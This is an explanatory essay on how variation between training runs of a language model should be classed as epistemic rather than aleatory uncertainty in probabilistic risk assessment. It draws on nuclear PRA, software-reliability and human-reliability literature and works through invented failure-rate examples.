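# Training-Run Randomness as Epistemic Uncertainty in AI Risk Models

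## Training runs, failure rates and two kinds of uncertainty

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer starts with random weights, and a computer adjusts them in small steps, over a huge body of text, until the program predicts text well. This process is called training. Chance enters it at several points, so training twice on the same data with the same code produces two different models. Usually only one of them goes into service. Anyone estimating the harm that model might do has to account for the randomness in its training, but it is not obvious where in the calculation that randomness belongs.

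### Recipes, runs and seeds

A *training recipe* is the data, architecture (the layout of the network), code and settings that the developer chooses in advance, but not the random choices. A *training run* is one execution of a recipe from start to finish, and it produces one model. For language models, a run has a long first stage, *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text, and a shorter *post-training* stage that shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses. However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "data recipe" to mean only the pretraining text and "run" to mean only pretraining.

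A *seed* is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The generator follows a fixed formula, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. In training, the seed normally determines the order of the data and the initial weights, which the software draws from something like a bell curve centred on zero. The software shuffles the examples and adjusts the weights on one small batch at a time, so the order affects the result. Some recipes add more randomness, for instance by altering training examples or by switching off random parts of the network at each step.

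Fixing the seed does not remove the randomness that comes from the hardware. Developers train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many cores and round each partial result, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. For some training operations, that order depends on which core finishes first. The effect on a single operation is tiny, and in one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) it was 0.003% of the output. Developers could turn off this randomness in the software library used for that test, which reduced speed by roughly 15%, but they could not control it with a seed.

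Over a whole run these tiny differences build up. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, starting from bit-identical weights. When they compared which jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) worked on each model, the reruns were only slightly closer to the original than models from a fresh seed. The seed therefore does not fully determine a run's result. Exact repetition is possible with enough care. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues used a record-and-replay method to reproduce seven deep-learning models exactly. The guidance from PyTorch, a widely used training library, covers repeatability only within one platform and software release.

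Few developers repeat large training runs, because they are so expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a project by Madaan and colleagues, who pretrained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. Each model took about 15,000 hours of GPU time, and the largest commercial models cost far more.

When a training run ends, the developer saves the weights to a file. This one set of weights is the *deployed model*. Serving more people means copying the file to more machines, so every copy has the same weights. Using the model does not repeat the random steps of training, such as drawing initial weights and shuffling the data.

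### What is still random in use

The developer cannot know which request will arrive next, but over time requests follow a *usage distribution*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. A coding assistant and a companion app may run on identical weights but have quite different usage distributions.

A language model's output also involves chance. For each next token (a word or a piece of one), the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one. This is *sampling randomness*. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the draws spread. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable candidate, which in principle removes the chance, but in practice the answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to the server's workload.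 A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size changes the order of the additions in the model's computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change the answers.

This variation reaches safety behaviour. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four openly available models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. Another AI model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. On 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. Some of that comes from changing the temperature and some from labelling errors, but at temperature 1.0 alone the figure still ran from about 13% to 24%. The weights never changed,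 so none of this variation can come from training. (Larsen's seeds start the draws of the output and have nothing to do with training seeds.)

### The failure rate per use

To put a number on a deployed model's risk, an analyst first has to say what counts as a failure, for example giving usable help with a dangerous request. The *failure rate per use*, written θ, is then the share of uses on which a given fixed model fails. It averages over the input that arrives and the output that the software draws:

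$$\theta = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of uses on which input $x$ arrives, and $f(x)$ is the chance that the sampled answer to $x$ is a failure. An invented assistant might look like this:

| Kind of request | Share of uses | Chance of failure | Contribution to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 1% | 1 in 500 | 0.00002 |
| Jailbreak attempt | 0.1% | 8 in 100 | 0.00008 |

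The contributions add up to θ = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 uses. The expected number of failures is this rate times the number of uses, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to deployed models. At a million uses a day, the hypothetical assistant would fail about 100 times daily.

θ belongs to a model and a usage distribution together. If attackers discover the assistant and jailbreak attempts rise to 1% of uses, θ goes up about eightfold with no change in the weights. It also depends on the definition of failure, which can be as narrow as harmful output only or wide enough to take in every answer that is not a clean refusal. And a test on one wording of one request says little about it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), rewriting a harmful query without changing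 its meaning was enough to change the probability of a harmful answer, although estimates over many queries did predict the risk on unseen ones.

Reliability engineers call the same quantity *probability of failure on demand* when they apply it to safety equipment. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe it as the proportion of failures in a hypothetical endless series of independently selected demands. Training a language model again with the same recipe would generally produce a somewhat different θ, and the size of the difference can only be found by measurement.

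### Probabilistic risk assessment

A failure rate is one input to a larger calculation, and the best-developed form of that calculation comes from nuclear engineering. In a *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), analysts work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*). According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale application was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its analysts used event trees, which start from a mishap and branch forward through the successes and failures that could follow, and fault trees, which start from an unwanted outcome and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

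Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and when it fails, the backup also fails 1 time in 50. If the core is damaged only when all three fail, the frequency of this sequence is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/50, or one in five million per year. The analyst does the same for every other sequence that ends in core damage and adds the results. The backup's failure rate has to account for anything that could disable both it and the emergency pump. Analysts pay particular attention to such shared problems, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

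Nobody knows these inputs exactly. The 1 in 100 for the pump might come from three failures in 300 recorded starts, and the true figure could easily be 1 in 50 or 1 in 300. So the analyst replaces each single figure with a probability distribution, a curve that shows how strongly the evidence favours each possible value. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the frequency of core damage and repeats this thousands of times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The result is a distribution for that frequency, and its width reflects the uncertainty about the inputs.

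Risk analysts have begun to build models of this form for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to completion, and the harm if it does. For cyberattacks, they break this down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each tactic and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity, and Monte Carlo simulation carries their uncertainty through to the result. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, prefer broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude, because there is so little data on rare AI harms. In models like these, θ could be the probability that an assistant's refusals fail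 on one attempt, with attackers' requests as the usage distribution.

The field is young, and Jackson and colleagues concluded from a workshop with 22 experts that there is no consensus yet on the state of the art. They also warn that classical PRA requires analysts to specify in advance how a system can fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a pump.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

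The pump involves two kinds of uncertainty. Whether it starts the next time operators need it is a matter of chance, but analysts may also not know whether its failure probability is really 1 in 100. The NRC's standard guidance on the subject, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), calls the first kind *aleatory uncertainty*. It comes from the randomness of the events themselves, and analysts cannot reduce it by learning more about the system. The second kind, *epistemic uncertainty*, comes from "lack of knowledge about or confidence in the system or model". The event trees and fault trees represent aleatory uncertainty, since they are made of events that may or may not happen.

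Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty further. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the value of an input, such as a component's failure probability, and analysts express it as a distribution over possible values. Doubt about θ for a deployed model fits this description. Model uncertainty arises where experts disagree about how to represent part of the system, and completeness uncertainty comes from what the analysts left out, knowingly or not.

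Littlewood and Rushby use a coin to distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, and can say only that heads has a probability of 0.5. This uncertainty is aleatory. Real coins may be biased, so the probability of heads is also uncertain. This uncertainty is epistemic, and evidence reduces it. After 1,000 tosses, the observed share of heads will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true probability, but the next toss will be as hard to predict as the first.

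*Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, observes that the uncertainty about a coin flip is all aleatory before the flip and all epistemic once the coin has landed but is still hidden under someone's hand. The amount of uncertainty is the same in both cases, and a rational person should bet the same way.

### One model, millions of uses

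A developer trains one model, tests it and serves it to millions of people. In the risk model, the developer must assign a probability to the event "the assistant helps with a dangerous request". The incoming request and the sampled answer are both random, but the failure rate θ also depends on the initial weights and data order of a training run that ended months ago.

Suppose the recipe could as easily have produced a model that fails once in 3,000 uses as one that fails once in 30,000. The developer tries 1,000 test requests and sees no failures, but cannot tell which model it has, since either would most likely pass. An analyst could average over the possible models and use the average as the chance of failure at every use, which combines the randomness of training with the randomness of requests. Or the analyst could treat the model's failure rate θ as a single unknown number, include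 the spread between runs in its distribution, and narrow that distribution with more testing. There is precedent for treating the making of a program as chance, since Littlewood and Rushby treat a program as a random pick from all possible programs. The National Academies panel held that whether an uncertainty is classified as chance or lack of knowledge depends on how the analyst models the problem.

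The thesis is that, once the developer has saved the weights, variation between training runs is epistemic uncertainty about which model the developer has and belongs in the distribution for θ. Only the input and the sampled output vary randomly from one use to the next.

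## Does the training draw count as chance or as ignorance?

A training run makes its random choices, together called the *training draw*, only once, and every later use of the model relies on the resulting weights. Testing those weights therefore reduces uncertainty about the failure rate. Because that rate is fixed and can be estimated from evidence, uncertainty about it fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

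The recipe from the earlier example is equally likely to produce a model that fails once in 3,000 uses or one that fails once in 30,000. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the developer has the worse kind of model drops only from 50% to 43%. After 20,000 tests without a failure, it is about 1 in 400. But if the developer now trains a second model with the same recipe, that model still has a 50% chance of being the worse kind, because the tests gave evidence only about the first model.

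Failures are informative in the same way. If the first user reports one, the odds that the developer has the worse kind of model move from even to 10 to 1, because that kind was ten times as likely to cause it. The chance of a failure at the next use then rises from about 1 in 5,500 to about 1 in 3,300. If every use drew a new model, the first failure would be no evidence about the next use, and the chance would stay at about 1 in 5,500.

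The argument holds only if all users use the same set of weights and tests can reveal the failure. The first condition is false if a service splits its traffic among five separately trained models. The second is doubtful if the tests don't resemble real use or if the failure is too rare to show up in any practical number of tests.

Several machine-learning papers also treat the training draw as epistemic. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) lists random initial weights and data order as sources of epistemic uncertainty and calls their contribution *procedural variability*. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) and *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) separate this contribution from the uncertainty due to a limited sample of training data.

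However, these papers address the slightly different question of how far a network's prediction might be from that of an ideal network. Researchers can shrink the procedural part of that gap by averaging many separately trained networks. A developer with a deployed model wants to know how often that one network fails, and averaging would replace it with a different system. According to *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023), procedural variability remains even with infinite training data. The developer needs test data from the finished model to learn which model they have.

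### A program as a random selection

Littlewood and Rushby classify a similar uncertainty the other way. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that its design might contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail, however long it is used.

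They assign a probability to the program being perfect, since nobody can be certain that it is. But there is only one program, and it either has a fault or doesn't, so it is not obvious what the probability refers to. They therefore treat the program as a random selection from all possible programs, with odds that depend on the problem and on how the team develops and checks its software. The probability of imperfection is then the share of selections that would turn out imperfect. They class the uncertainty about the selection as aleatory and irreducible. The only epistemic uncertainty comes from assessors not knowing the exact share.

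This picture suits neural networks better than it suits the software Littlewood and Rushby had in mind. Nobody can rerun a team of programmers from the same starting point, but anyone with enough money can run a training recipe a hundred times and count the bad models. The training software actually draws the initial weights at random. The share of bad models is a property of the recipe and doesn't depend on what anyone believes, which fits conventional definitions of aleatory uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes aleatory uncertainty as independent of the analyst's knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a property of the structure under study, and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer.

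Ordinary risk assessment works similarly. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) explains a pump's probability of failure on demand as the fraction that would fail in a large imagined population of equivalent pumps. The analyst's pump is one member of that population. By analogy, a deployed model is one member of the population of models that its training recipe could produce.

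Littlewood and Rushby ask assessors to state their degree of belief that the program fails on at least one demand, and to revise it as evidence comes in. The strongest evidence comes from testing and analysing the program itself. If a test reveals even one failure, the claim of perfection is false and the builders must replace the whole system. This evidence concerns one particular program, and it narrows an uncertainty that Littlewood and Rushby had called irreducible.

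Suppose 1 program in 10 from some development process is imperfect, and the imperfect ones fail once in 1,000 demands. If one program passes 5,000 tests without failing, the probability that it is imperfect falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 1,300. The estimate for the process hardly changes. If the 1 in 10 came from ten earlier programs, the new one lowers it to about 1 in 11, which is the chance that the next program will be imperfect.

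Littlewood and Rushby could reply that checking is part of the process that sets the odds. If an assessor imagined selecting only from programs that pass 5,000 tests, about 1 in 1,300 of those would be imperfect, so the arithmetic agrees. But that share falls with every further test, so the uncertainty is reducible. Littlewood and Rushby apply this standard to a related property when they decline to class "has a valid proof of correctness" as aleatory, because a proof depends on a specification that might be wrong, which is a reducible source of uncertainty. They also remark that knowing how a team built a system is little guide to its reliability, since a particular system can be very different from the average.

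Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, keep the same two levels. In one of their examples an assessor is 95% confident that the probability of imperfection is below 1 in 100. For a single program, the extra level makes no difference to the chance of imperfection. If the true share is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the chance that one program is imperfect is 10%, exactly as if the assessor knew the share to be 10%. With 100 programs from the same process it does matter: a known share of 10% means about 10 bad programs, while the uncertain share means about 5 or about 15. (The bound that Littlewood and Rushby derive for two channels together doesn't need the aleatory label either, as long as the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent.)

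Their classification therefore fits the training process well, but it fits a single finished program much less well, because the tests they recommend reduce the very uncertainty being classified.

### A label that the modeller chooses

On a third view, the label depends on what the modeller can do. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label can therefore change over time.

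ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* illustrates this with a chatbot that is unsure how to answer a user's question. The uncertainty is reducible as long as the chatbot can ask follow-up questions. When it stops asking and has to answer, the remaining uncertainty becomes aleatory, at least until it thinks of another question. Uncertainty about a training run changes in the opposite direction, from aleatory to reducible, because there are no weights to test until the run has happened. The same change occurs when the National Academies panel's coin lands.

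Several recent papers re-examine the distinction between chance and ignorance and reach conclusions close to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model of the problem. Even a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the labels "functional rather than metaphysical", because the boundary lies wherever the analyst decides to stop refining the model.

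*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also treats the split as dependent on the model, and it distinguishes the source of an uncertainty from its nature. Suppose a physicist counts random events to estimate how often they occur. The uncertainty in the estimate has a random source, but it is epistemic by nature, because the rate is fixed and more counting would estimate it more precisely. This distinction answers the best argument for calling the training draw aleatory, which is that the draw came from a random number generator. The source is chance, but the uncertainty that remains after the run is epistemic because it concerns a fixed number.

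*Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, warns that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can be ambiguous and that researchers use them inconsistently. ICLR Blogposts gives an example in which two respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. A learner knows that the probability of some outcome is either 0 or 1, but not which. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining candidates, but close to zero if it depends on how many candidates remain. A developer who knows that the model is one of two kinds is in much the same position.

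The post also reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that estimate both uncertainties, and found correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates. Such high correlations make it hard to distinguish the two uncertainties from a model's predictions. The training draw is easier to isolate, because researchers can hold the recipe fixed and train again.

Even if the label is a choice, it can change what a decision-maker sees. Unwin and colleagues tested this on a model of cracking in reactor welds. In their simulation, an outer loop drew values for the epistemic inputs, and for each set of those values an inner loop drew many values for the aleatory inputs. They then moved inputs from one category to the other and compared the results. The categories made no difference when they pooled all the results into one distribution. But they concluded that if analysts keep the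 two kinds apart, the insights for decisions are unlikely in general to survive reclassification. This was a limited analysis of one model, but in any such simulation, moving an input from the outer loop to the inner loop changes which results share a value of that input.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition works poorly for very rare failures. If a failure happens once in a billion uses, no developer can run the billions of realistic tests needed to measure its rate. Unless there is another way to learn the rate, the definition makes the uncertainty aleatory. An analyst might then draw a new failure rate for every use, even though all users share one set of weights and bad weights would be bad for everyone. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that analysts may miss this if they mischaracterize the uncertainty. The dependence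 comes from sharing an unknown value, whether or not anyone can learn that value.

### Four cases

The three positions give the following answers about the variation between training runs, or, in the last row, between people.

| Situation | Fixed-draw argument | Littlewood and Rushby | Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chance, with one outcome for all later uses | Chance | Chance for this run; lack of knowledge about the recipe |
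| After training, before testing | Lack of knowledge | Chance | Lack of knowledge, if tests can reveal the failure |
| Regulator approving a recipe | Depends on how many models follow | Chance | Depends on whether the regulator can test each model |
| Human operator | Chance, as far as different people respond | Chance, by analogy | Lack of knowledge, if the plant can assess its staff |

Before training, it works best to picture the model as randomly selected. There is no model to test yet, but the developer can learn about the recipe by running it several times on a smaller scale, if small runs are a fair guide to large ones. Even so, a forecast made at this stage should not draw a new model for each use, because the run will produce one set of weights and all later uses will depend on it.

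Random seeds complicate the idea that aleatory uncertainty exists independently of anyone's knowledge. Once the developer has picked the seed, only hardware effects can still change the outcome, but nobody can learn the outcome without running the training. On the pragmatic view, the uncertainty still counts as chance for practical purposes. It is harder to classify if chance must be independent of what anyone knows.

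After training but before testing, the developer's probabilities are the same as they were just before the run, since no new evidence has come in. But the developer can now test the model itself. Learning more about the recipe requires more training runs, while learning about the deployed model requires only test requests. A developer who regards the draw as irreducible chance could overlook the test evidence, which is cheaper and more relevant.

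Suppose 40 hospitals each plan to train their own assistant with a regulator-approved recipe, and half of all runs give the worse kind of model. The regulator can expect roughly 20 hospitals to end up with a bad one. For the regulator, the variation between runs is a frequency in a population, as in Littlewood and Rushby's scheme. Each hospital, however, has a single model of unknown quality and can test it. The regulator could require those tests as a condition of approval, which would let hospitals discover and fix part of the variation.

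If one company instead trains a single model with the approved recipe and ships copies to all 40 hospitals, the draw happens only once. Either all the hospitals have a bad model or none do, so the result of approving the recipe depends on that one run.

Nuclear risk analysts have long estimated how often human operators make mistakes. A standard reference is Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, known as THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). For each kind of task, the 1980 draft on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's site gives an error probability with a range around it, such as 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02). The range covers both variation among people and conditions and uncertainty in the estimates themselves, many of which rest on judgement.

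The draft holds that one person's performance generally varies much less from day to day than performance does between people. Its working hypothesis for most tasks is that the error rate at the 95th percentile of trained staff is about four times the rate at the 5th percentile. The published ranges are wider to allow for other uncertainties.

An analyst who draws one value from such a range and applies it to the whole plant wrongly treats the staff as one person of unknown ability. Drawing a new value for every task is also wrong, because all tasks share the same uncertainty about the average. The analyst needs to model variation among staff separately from uncertainty about their average.

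Joe and Boring (2014), in *Individual Differences in Human Reliability Analysis*, report that most methods assume an average operator and treat differences between operators and crews as random. They argue that these differences should count as epistemic. In a large international study, crews with the same scenario, indicators, procedures and training still made different decisions, and other research has linked performance to factors such as cognitive ability, emotional stability and team communication. If these causes are measurable, analysts can reduce the uncertainty by studying them.

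Joe and Boring's evidence supports the claim that a plant could identify its weaker crews, but the plant still doesn't know who will be on shift when a pipe breaks. Suppose six crews take equal turns, and their error probabilities on some task are 0.5%, 0.7%, 0.9%, 1.1%, 1.4% and 2%. Even a manager who knows all six figures can give only the average, 1.1%, as the chance of an error in the next emergency. The differences between crews act as chance, even though they can be measured. Any uncertainty about the 1.1% itself is epistemic, and it carries over from one emergency to the next.

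In this example, chance enters once per emergency rather than once per task. The same crew will probably handle every alarm until its shift ends, so a weak crew will be weak throughout. The draft handbook says the most common mistake inexperienced analysts make is ignoring the relationships among operators and between operators and their working conditions.

A deployed model is like one operator who works every shift at every site. Sampling randomness corresponds to the operator's day-to-day variation, and differences between training runs to differences between people. Because no colleague takes over on the next shift, a model that is worse than average for its recipe stays worse until the developer changes or replaces it. Plants also narrow the differences between people, as the handbook notes, because they usually retrain, reassign or dismiss staff who consistently perform badly. But a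 developer who has trained only one model has no other model from the same recipe to compare it with.

### Counting the draws

The crews and the model differ in how often the draw happens. Whether anyone could learn the result is a separate question. The crews' error rates can be measured, even though a different crew may respond each time, and a one-in-a-billion failure rate is the same for every user even though it is practically unmeasurable. As a working rule, the calculation should therefore repeat the draw as many times as it happens within the period and population that the risk model covers.

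For one deployed model over one year, the simulation draws a single failure rate θ and applies it to every use, while the requests and the sampled answers vary from use to use. This matches the two-layer structure that Li and colleagues describe, with epistemic uncertainty (here, θ) in the outer layer and aleatory uncertainty (here, the requests and answers) in the inner one. They observe that engineers still often mix the two, and warn that this can bias the results.

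At the other extreme, a service might train a small new model for every request. Each request would have its own training draw, so the analyst could average over training runs and use the result as the chance of failure per request. That average would still be uncertain, and this uncertainty would belong in the outer layer.

Most cases are in between. A service that splits its traffic among five separately trained models has five draws, however many people use it. A developer who trains a new version from scratch every quarter has four a year. If those versions use the same recipe, any uncertainty about the recipe's average quality applies to all of them, so the analyst should draw that quantity only once.

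Pretraining draws and post-training draws can need to be counted separately. A company might pretrain one model and then post-train it every month, starting from the same pretrained weights each time. In a year, that makes twelve post-training draws but only one pretraining draw. If the pretraining run happened to leave the model open to some jailbreak, and post-training doesn't fix it, all twelve versions will have the same weakness.

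The rule still requires judgement, because the analyst has to choose the period and the population. An insurer that covers a hundred companies, each with a separately trained model, is exposed to a hundred draws and can expect good and bad ones to balance out to some extent, while each company is exposed to only one. The insurer and a company can agree on every fact about the recipe and still be right to classify the same variation differently, because they are calculating different risks.

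## Separating training, input and sampling randomness

An analyst has to model each random draw separately to repeat it as often as it happens. A deployed language model involves three draws: the training run, the request and the sampled answer.

### The three-level model

Let π stand for a training run and the model that comes out of it. The recipe's distribution S gives the probability of each possible π, and the usage distribution Q gives the probability of each input x. Finally, ω(π, x) is the chance that model π fails on input x, counting only the randomness in how the software samples the answer. Averaging ω over the inputs gives the failure rate per use:

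$$\theta(\pi) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\omega(\pi, x)$$

This is the same θ as before, with Q(x) in place of P(x) and ω(π, x) in place of f(x) to show that the chance of failure depends on the training run.

The input x has to include everything the model receives, so for a chatbot it includes the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Engineers at Brookhaven National Laboratory made a similar point about reactor software in the NRC's 2011 draft *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems*. They count a whole series of sensor readings as one test case, because earlier readings can affect how the software responds to the latest one. They mention the Patriot missile system, in which a small numerical error grew for as long as the system ran, so short tests might have missed it.

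Suppose that 95% of runs of some recipe give a good model, with θ = 0.0001, and 5% give a bad one, with θ = 0.02. These invented rates could arise as follows:

| Kind of request | Share of uses (Q) | Chance of failure, good model | Chance of failure, bad model | Average over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 2% | 0.1% | 60% | 3.1% |
| Jailbreak attempt | 1% | 0.8% | 80% | 4.8% |
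| All requests | 100% | θ = 0.01% | θ = 2% | m = 0.11% |

The mean of θ over runs, m, is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001095, or about 0.0011. No run has that rate, because each run's θ is either about one-eleventh of m or about 18 times m.

Software engineers have worked with two of the three levels for decades. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe a model that goes back to Eckhardt and Lee in 1985. The program π is drawn at random from a distribution S, as in Littlewood and Rushby's picture, and the demand x is drawn at random from a distribution Q. The score is 1 if the program fails on the demand and 0 if it doesn't, so a given program fails on a given demand either every time or never. Replacing the score with a failure probability ω from 0 to 1 gives the three-level model, and conventional software is the special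 case in which sampling has no effect.

The extension changes little, because the analyst can count the random numbers used for sampling as part of the input. Every answer is then predictable, and ω is 0 or 1 again. For one model that receives a fresh request each time, counting the random numbers as input or leaving them out gives the same results. The results differ when someone sends the same request twice, because the random numbers change each time.

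Popov and Littlewood also use θ, but for the average over programs on one fixed demand, which they call the demand's difficulty. Their θ is in the right-hand column of the table, while θ(π) is in the bottom row. Averaging either the column or the row gives m.

### The variance of the number of failures

Let N be the number of failures in n uses of one deployed model. Assume that once the model is fixed, the uses are independent, each with a fresh input from Q and a fresh sample. The expected number of failures is nm. The variance of N is the sum of the variances of the individual uses plus the covariances between them.

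A single use fails with probability m, averaged over runs, so its variance is m(1 − m). For two different uses, a model with failure rate θ fails on both with probability θ². Averaged over runs, the chance of a double failure is E[θ²]. If the two uses had nothing in common, it would be m². The difference, E[θ²] − m², is the covariance, and it is also V, the variance of θ over runs. There are n uses and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of uses, so

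$$\mathrm{Var}(N) = n\,m(1-m) + n(n-1)\,V$$

The term n·m(1 − m) is the variance N would have if every use drew its own model from the recipe. The term n(n − 1)·V is the variance added when all uses share one model. With n = 1 there are no pairs of uses, so the second term is zero, and someone who uses the model once needs to know only m. As n grows, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of uses, so the second term comes to dominate.

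In the example, V = 0.95 × 0.05 × (0.02 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0000188.

| Uses (n) | Expected failures | n·m(1 − m) | n(n − 1)·V | Standard deviation, one shared model | Standard deviation, new model each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 11 | 1,881 | 43 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,095 | 1,094 | 18.8 million | 4,337 | 33 |

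The two terms are equal at about 59 uses, which a busy service passes within seconds. Over 10,000 uses, a good model would fail about once and a bad one about 200 times. An analyst who draws a new model for every use would instead predict 11 failures, give or take 3, but the chance of seeing between 8 and 14 is about 1 in 100,000. The standard deviation of 43 is correct but describes the spread poorly, because the likely outcomes lie in two separate groups.

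### What resampling one model measures

Only θ matters when counting one model's failures on fresh requests, regardless of how much of the chance comes from the request and how much from the sampling. That split does matter for testing and for anyone who can retry a request.

A researcher can measure sampling randomness by drawing many answers with the weights, request and temperature fixed. The share of failures estimates ω(π, x) for that model and request. The researcher learns nothing about other training runs of the same recipe and little about other requests.

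In Larsen's study of refusals, which had 20 answers to each request, the label changed on an average of 24.9% of requests across the four models when there were three labels. This share is not a failure rate, because the change can be from a refusal to a partial answer. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. Instability was much more common on some topics than others. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed on 89% of the 112 requests that involved copyright, but on none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

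Twenty tries are also too few to find rare failures. If ω is 0.5% for some request, there is a 90% chance that 20 answers contain no failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call ω the *elicitation probability* of a query and report that it is small but nonzero for many queries, including jailbreaks that seem not to work. For much of their work, they specify a harmful output, such as a sentence on how to make a toxic gas, and calculate the probability that the model would produce it, instead of counting failures. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in a small test to the highest in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

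Those forecasts apply to a particular set of weights. Training again with the same recipe would change ω for every query, so a developer would have to measure again.

Taking only one answer per request causes a different problem, because sampling randomness can't then be separated from the effects of the prompt or the model. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs came from resampling the same model.

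Someone who draws one answer per prompt would wrongly attribute that variance to the prompt or the choice of model. Similarly, a developer who compares two training runs using one answer per request will count sampling noise as a difference between the runs.

### What temperature zero removes and leaves

At temperature 0, ω is in principle 0 or 1 for every request, as in Popov and Littlewood's model of conventional programs. This makes the AI model consistent but not necessarily safe, because if its most probable answer to a request is harmful, it gives that answer every time. In Larsen's tests, the models complied least often at temperature 1.0, in 3.0% of answers, perhaps because very random answers are less coherent and fail to engage with the request.

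Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

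A developer therefore needs to fix the seed to control sampling and use calculations that don't depend on the batch to address numerical differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. These differences are easiest to see at temperature 0, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that they also shift token probabilities at higher temperatures.

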